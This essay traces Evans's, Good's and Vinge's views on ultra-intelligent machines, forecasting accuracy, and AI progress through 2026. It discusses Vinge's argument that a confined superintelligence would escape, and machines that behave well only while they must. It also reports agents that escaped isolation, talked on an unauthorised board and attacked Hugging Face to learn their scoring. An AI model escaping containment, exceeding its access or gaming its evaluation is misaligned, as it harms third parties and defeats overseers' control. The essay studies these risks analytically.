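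Vinge took a similar view. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He thought intelligent machines would probably need hardware as powerful as a brain, but would arrive only after hardware had gone well past that point, because the software would take many false starts. He described a 1992 workshop where most participants thought hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, and that computers might be ten billion times too weak. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

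Cheap chips could not supply the missing ideas, but they made experiments cheaper. They would matter more if machines could acquire most of their abilities by learning.

### Helper or successor

Peltu, in his PCW tribute, said that Evans believed ultra-intelligent machines would become a "beneficial intellectual helpmate to Man", and attributed this belief to "optimistic technological enthusiasm". Evans may have been less comfortable with the prospect than Peltu suggested. In the BBC interview broadcast after his death, he spoke of "benevolent slavery", which conflicts with the idea of a helpmate if he meant that people would be the slaves.

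Evans's comparison with steam suggests a helper, because the owner of a steam engine still decides what to do with it. If computers only amplified thought, people would stay in charge in the same way. But Good's machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity, including deciding what to do, so Evans needed another reason to think it would keep helping them.

According to Hillary, Evans asked near the end of the book whether super-intelligent computers might find great intelligence unpleasant and decide to limit their own development. This would prevent an intelligence explosion only if the machines had feelings and practically all of them made the same decision, because a single exception could continue developing. An unhappy machine might also change whatever was making it unhappy and keep its intelligence.

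Machines could have a better reason to stop. A machine about to design a cleverer successor could not be sure that the successor would share its aims, which is the same problem people have. But it would hold back only until it had solved that problem, and the solution might benefit the machine and not us.

People's feelings about the machines matter too, because someone who loves a machine is less likely to notice that it has stopped being a helper. Hillary mentions Evans's remark that university doctors were seeing introverted students who had formed emotional attachments to computers. Good had written in 1965 that people would fear and respect ultra-intelligent machines, and perhaps love them.

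Evans died before he could discuss any of this with Good in the last programme of his own series. Good's fellow guests were James Martin, who wrote about computer networks, Barrie Sherman of the union ASTMS, and Tom Stonier, a professor at Bradford who studied how technology changes society. D'Addario thought the four discussed the future as if they had just read the newspapers of 2013. Those newspapers had a good deal about automation and jobs but much less about ultra-intelligent machines, so D'Addario's comparison is better evidence of the guests' foresight about work than it is support for Good's argument.

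Vinge thought that a machine like Good's would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. But humans, unlike those animals, would be designing the more intelligent being, and might be able to make it care about them. Vinge therefore needed to show that human designers would fail to do this, and he offered two arguments.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, thought that people could confine ultra-intelligent machines and use their results safely. Vinge replied by asking readers to imagine being prisoners whose masters thought a million times more slowly. Such a prisoner would have a year to think for every half-minute that passed outside, and would surely find a way to escape. This argument is strong if the guards talk with the prisoner, but weaker if the machine's only output is, say, a mathematical proof that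 a simple program can check.

Vinge also argued that rules built into the machine's mind, if strict enough to work, would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted machine, so competition would favour the more dangerous version. This is doubtful, because a machine that ignores its owner's wishes is not much use to the owner, and reliability is part of what people pay for. His argument would work better for a machine that behaved well only for as long as it had to, because buyers could not tell it from a safe one.

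Vinge was not certain of disaster, and he conceded that a creature people built from scratch might be much kinder than one that had evolved through deadly competition. He also liked the idea of "intelligence amplification", with people and computers working as a team. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. Such a team is close to the helpmate Evans hoped for, and it fits the comparison with steam because the person still does some of the thinking. But Vinge did not find this approach clearly safer, since it could create a "rather sinister elite" with all the usual human rivalries.

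### Whether anyone could stop it

None of Peltu, Shafer and Hillary mentions any proposal by Evans to halt the work. According to Shafer's review in Reason, Evans called the Computer Revolution unstoppable, but he was referring to computers in general. Hillary reports a question about whether the machines, rather than people, would call a halt.

Evans thought the computer revolution was unstoppable because firms had to compete, and Vinge said much the same about superhuman intelligence. Vinge thought that even if every government understood the threat and was deadly afraid of it, each advance in automation would bring such an economic or military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Evans was cheerful about this because he expected the revolution to end well. But competition only explains why people would build the machines, and gives no reason to think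 the machines would be benevolent.

Good came to agree with the pessimists. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant in Virginia, who was close to him for thirty years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In a 1998 autobiographical note, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in the first sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover, and he compared people to lemmings. He still seems to have expected the explosion, but he had lost hope that the machines would be docile.

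His pessimism depends on countries fearing each other more than they fear the machines. The history of other dangerous technologies doesn't settle whether they would. Most countries agreed in the 1970s to give up biological weapons, which can easily harm the side that uses them, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly kept making the weapons.

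## How the forecast of machine intelligence has fared

Good predicted several dates for his ultra-intelligent machine, and all were too early. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. By 1970 Good expected the machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Evans wrote his book in 1978, the year of Good's early guess. According to a Brazilian review of the book, *Resenha bibliográfica* (1984), his short-term future ran to 1982, his medium term to 1990 and his long term to 2000. But his only dated forecast for machine intelligence was the "substantial and dramatic advances" listed in Dunham's *The Mighty Micro*, so Good's twentieth-century odds should not count against him. The back cover, which Gizmodo reprinted, did advertise "ultra-informed machines programmed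 to solve world problems", but a copywriter wrote that, and being informed is much easier for a machine than being intelligent. Google's index, for example, passed a billion web pages in 2000.

### What machines could do in 2000

"Dramatic" is a vague word, so the dated forecast is hard to prove outright wrong. Chess is the best evidence in its favour. In 1978 David Levy, a Scottish international master, played one of the strongest programs of the day for a bet and beat it by 3½ points to 1½. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Deep Blue had 480 chips designed for chess and could examine about 200 million positions a second, so cheap, fast processors were a large part of the reason it won.

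Speech recognition, Evans's own field, had gone less well. In American government tests in 2000, one of the best systems got about a quarter of the words wrong in ordinary telephone conversations. Dictation programs did much better, but only with a careful speaker whose voice they had learned. Machines were even worse at holding a conversation. Turing had predicted in 1950 that by about 2000, 30% of questioners would mistake a computer for a person after five minutes, but no program was close to achieving this.

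Around the turn of the millennium, The Independent wrote that artificial intelligence was the one prediction that "came up very short". The Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* gave an economic reason: manufacturers wanted robot arms and had little use for general intelligence. This is a problem for Evans's forecast, which relied on competition to drive progress. But the newspaper's argument held only while a general machine cost more than a collection of narrow ones. Companies now sell the same model to programmers, lawyers and students, because training one large model is cheaper than writing a separate program for each of them.

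Evans was right about chess by 2000 and about little else in AI. The extra decade he allowed himself makes little difference, because the advances most people would call dramatic began with image recognition in 2012 and reached the public with ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed Turing's test in a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. When it was instructed to play a particular character, judges took it for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Evans had the direction of progress right but was roughly fifteen to twenty years early.

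Evans also expected such advances to transform daily life, and that change has come more slowly. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) acknowledges that the Turing test went "whooshing by" and that not much about the world changed.

### How other forecasters did

Evans was more hopeful than most specialists of his day. Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973 and found that few experts after that discussed human-level machines as a prospect for the next few decades. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, said in 1977 that they would take "five to 500 years".

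Muehlhauser also reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The first group was wrong. In 2022, 50 years after the survey, ChatGPT could not match an adult at everything, so the most cautious group did best.

More expertise would probably not have helped Evans. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found that predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, with no visible difference between experts and non-experts. One of their case studies is the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the founders of the field expected rapid progress. They judged the conference proposal to be the most reliable estimate available at the time, but it was wildly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus,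 an outsider whom AI researchers disliked, did much better in his criticism of them.

Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that forecasts from explicit models beat forecasts from judgement. Evans's record fits this well. He correctly predicted cheap chips by extending a trend that had already run for years, but no comparable trend linked the number of transistors on a chip to intelligence, so for AI he had to rely on his judgement.

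Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 list of a hundred innovations likely by 2000 shows a similar pattern. Open Philanthropy considered the pair overconfident because they had apparently expected 90 to 95% of the list to come true. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that an expert panel had judged fewer than half of the forecasts correct, but about 80% of those in computing and communications, where costs had fallen steadily.

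The length of a forecast also affects its accuracy. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for both 2009 and 2019. Armstrong and colleagues found the 2009 set surprisingly accurate, though less so than Kurzweil thought. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) rated only about a quarter of the later set true or weakly true, and half outright false. Kurzweil made those predictions twenty years ahead, about as far ahead as Evans was looking.

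None of this is evidence that ultra-intelligent machines would never come. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, when he could still write that nothing resembled a generally intelligent machine. Dunham was less confident, writing in 2017 that advanced AI "may still be as far away as ever". He kept the sentence when he reposted the piece in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out.

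### Good's definition in late 2026

The undated forecast of ultra-intelligent machines looks much better now. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which a large part of theoretical computer science depended. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for yes-or-no variables that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables.

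With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Researchers knew much better methods than trying them all, but each extra variable still multiplied the worst-case work by about 1.3. The hypothesis was that some fixed factor greater than one would always remain. The model found a method for which the average factor per variable shrinks towards one as the puzzle grows. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that one of its models had found the core of such a method without human input ten days before OpenAI's release.

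Lighthill had blamed the combinatorial explosion for much of AI's disappointing record. It took a machine to discover that, for very large puzzles of this kind, the explosion is milder than most experts had believed.

OpenAI has also announced results on old problems in geometry and cryptography. On October 6 it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and it withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, says the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. That rate is low, but these were research problems, and most of them got a single prompt.

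Good's ultra-intelligent machine had to far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Today's machines do so in chess and some kinds of mathematics, but not in everything, and some of their clearest failures are in ordinary engineering. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

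### Machines that help to design machines

A machine that excelled only at AI research might still be enough to start Good's intelligence explosion. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.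 On the simplest reading, the pace would have risen by only a fifth without it.

These numbers are uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly. Progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work.

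A doubling is also small compared with the growth in code output. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, argued that research does not speed up as much as code output grows. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results, eliminating the coding time still leaves half a week of work, so research can go at most twice as fast until machines can do the other half too.

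Ajeya Cotra, who is also at METR but did not work on the assessment, was more alarmed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she wrote that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that "if". Suppose a year's progress now takes six months. If each further step of the same size takes half as long as the one before, the steps take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and they all fit within a year. If the pace stays at double, ten years of progress takes five. METR measured one speed-up, which is consistent with either scenario. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which makes the faster scenario harder to dismiss than it was when Good wrote, but doesn't justify his "unquestionably".

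### Chips, methods and data

Evans's premise was about hardware, and hardware was certainly necessary. The 2012 advance in image recognition came from AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues in Toronto trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The training took about half a billion billion arithmetic operations. A Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, could do about 160 million a second at its peak and would have needed about a century. Krizhevsky finished in under a week using two graphics cards made for video games, a consumer market that had again paid for the development of hardware with serious uses.

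But AlexNet also depended on a method of training many-layered networks that became widely known only in 1986, and on photographs posted online. Later language models learned from text on the same open internet, which Evans seems to have missed. Better methods have continued to matter. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. Over those seven years, chips improving at their traditional rate would have cut the cost by a factor of about 11.

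METR's assessment is similar. According to Lorica, METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. However, that finding is about the change in pace, and Anthropic was using enormous amounts of computing power both before and after it.

McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He was right that ideas were missing, but he badly underestimated the cost. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, addressed both needs. He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of hardware, considered how people might create the software, and made a case for superhuman AI by about 2033. Unlike Good's forecast, Bostrom's has not yet passed its date.

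### Partner or problem

Peltu thought Evans expected a helpmate, and for scientists AI has become one. When OpenAI described researchers' work with GPT-5, its main model of 2025, it warned that the model could invent citations and produce plausible but false proofs, so an expert had to check everything. Checking has since become easier in mathematics. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with proof code that a computer can verify. A mathematician can use such a proof without trusting the machine that wrote it, which is close to what Drexler had hoped for.

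Agents that can act on other computers are harder to confine. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

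The agents were very different from Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner. They were not ultra-intelligent and showed no sign of trying to rule anyone, but they still got out, in pursuit of a marking scheme. A more capable machine with an equally petty aim could do far more damage. This is a serious problem for Evans's optimism, because he expected help from much more powerful machines.

Some of the people building them are also worried. In September, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up the company's research. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, over the same holiday weekend, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.
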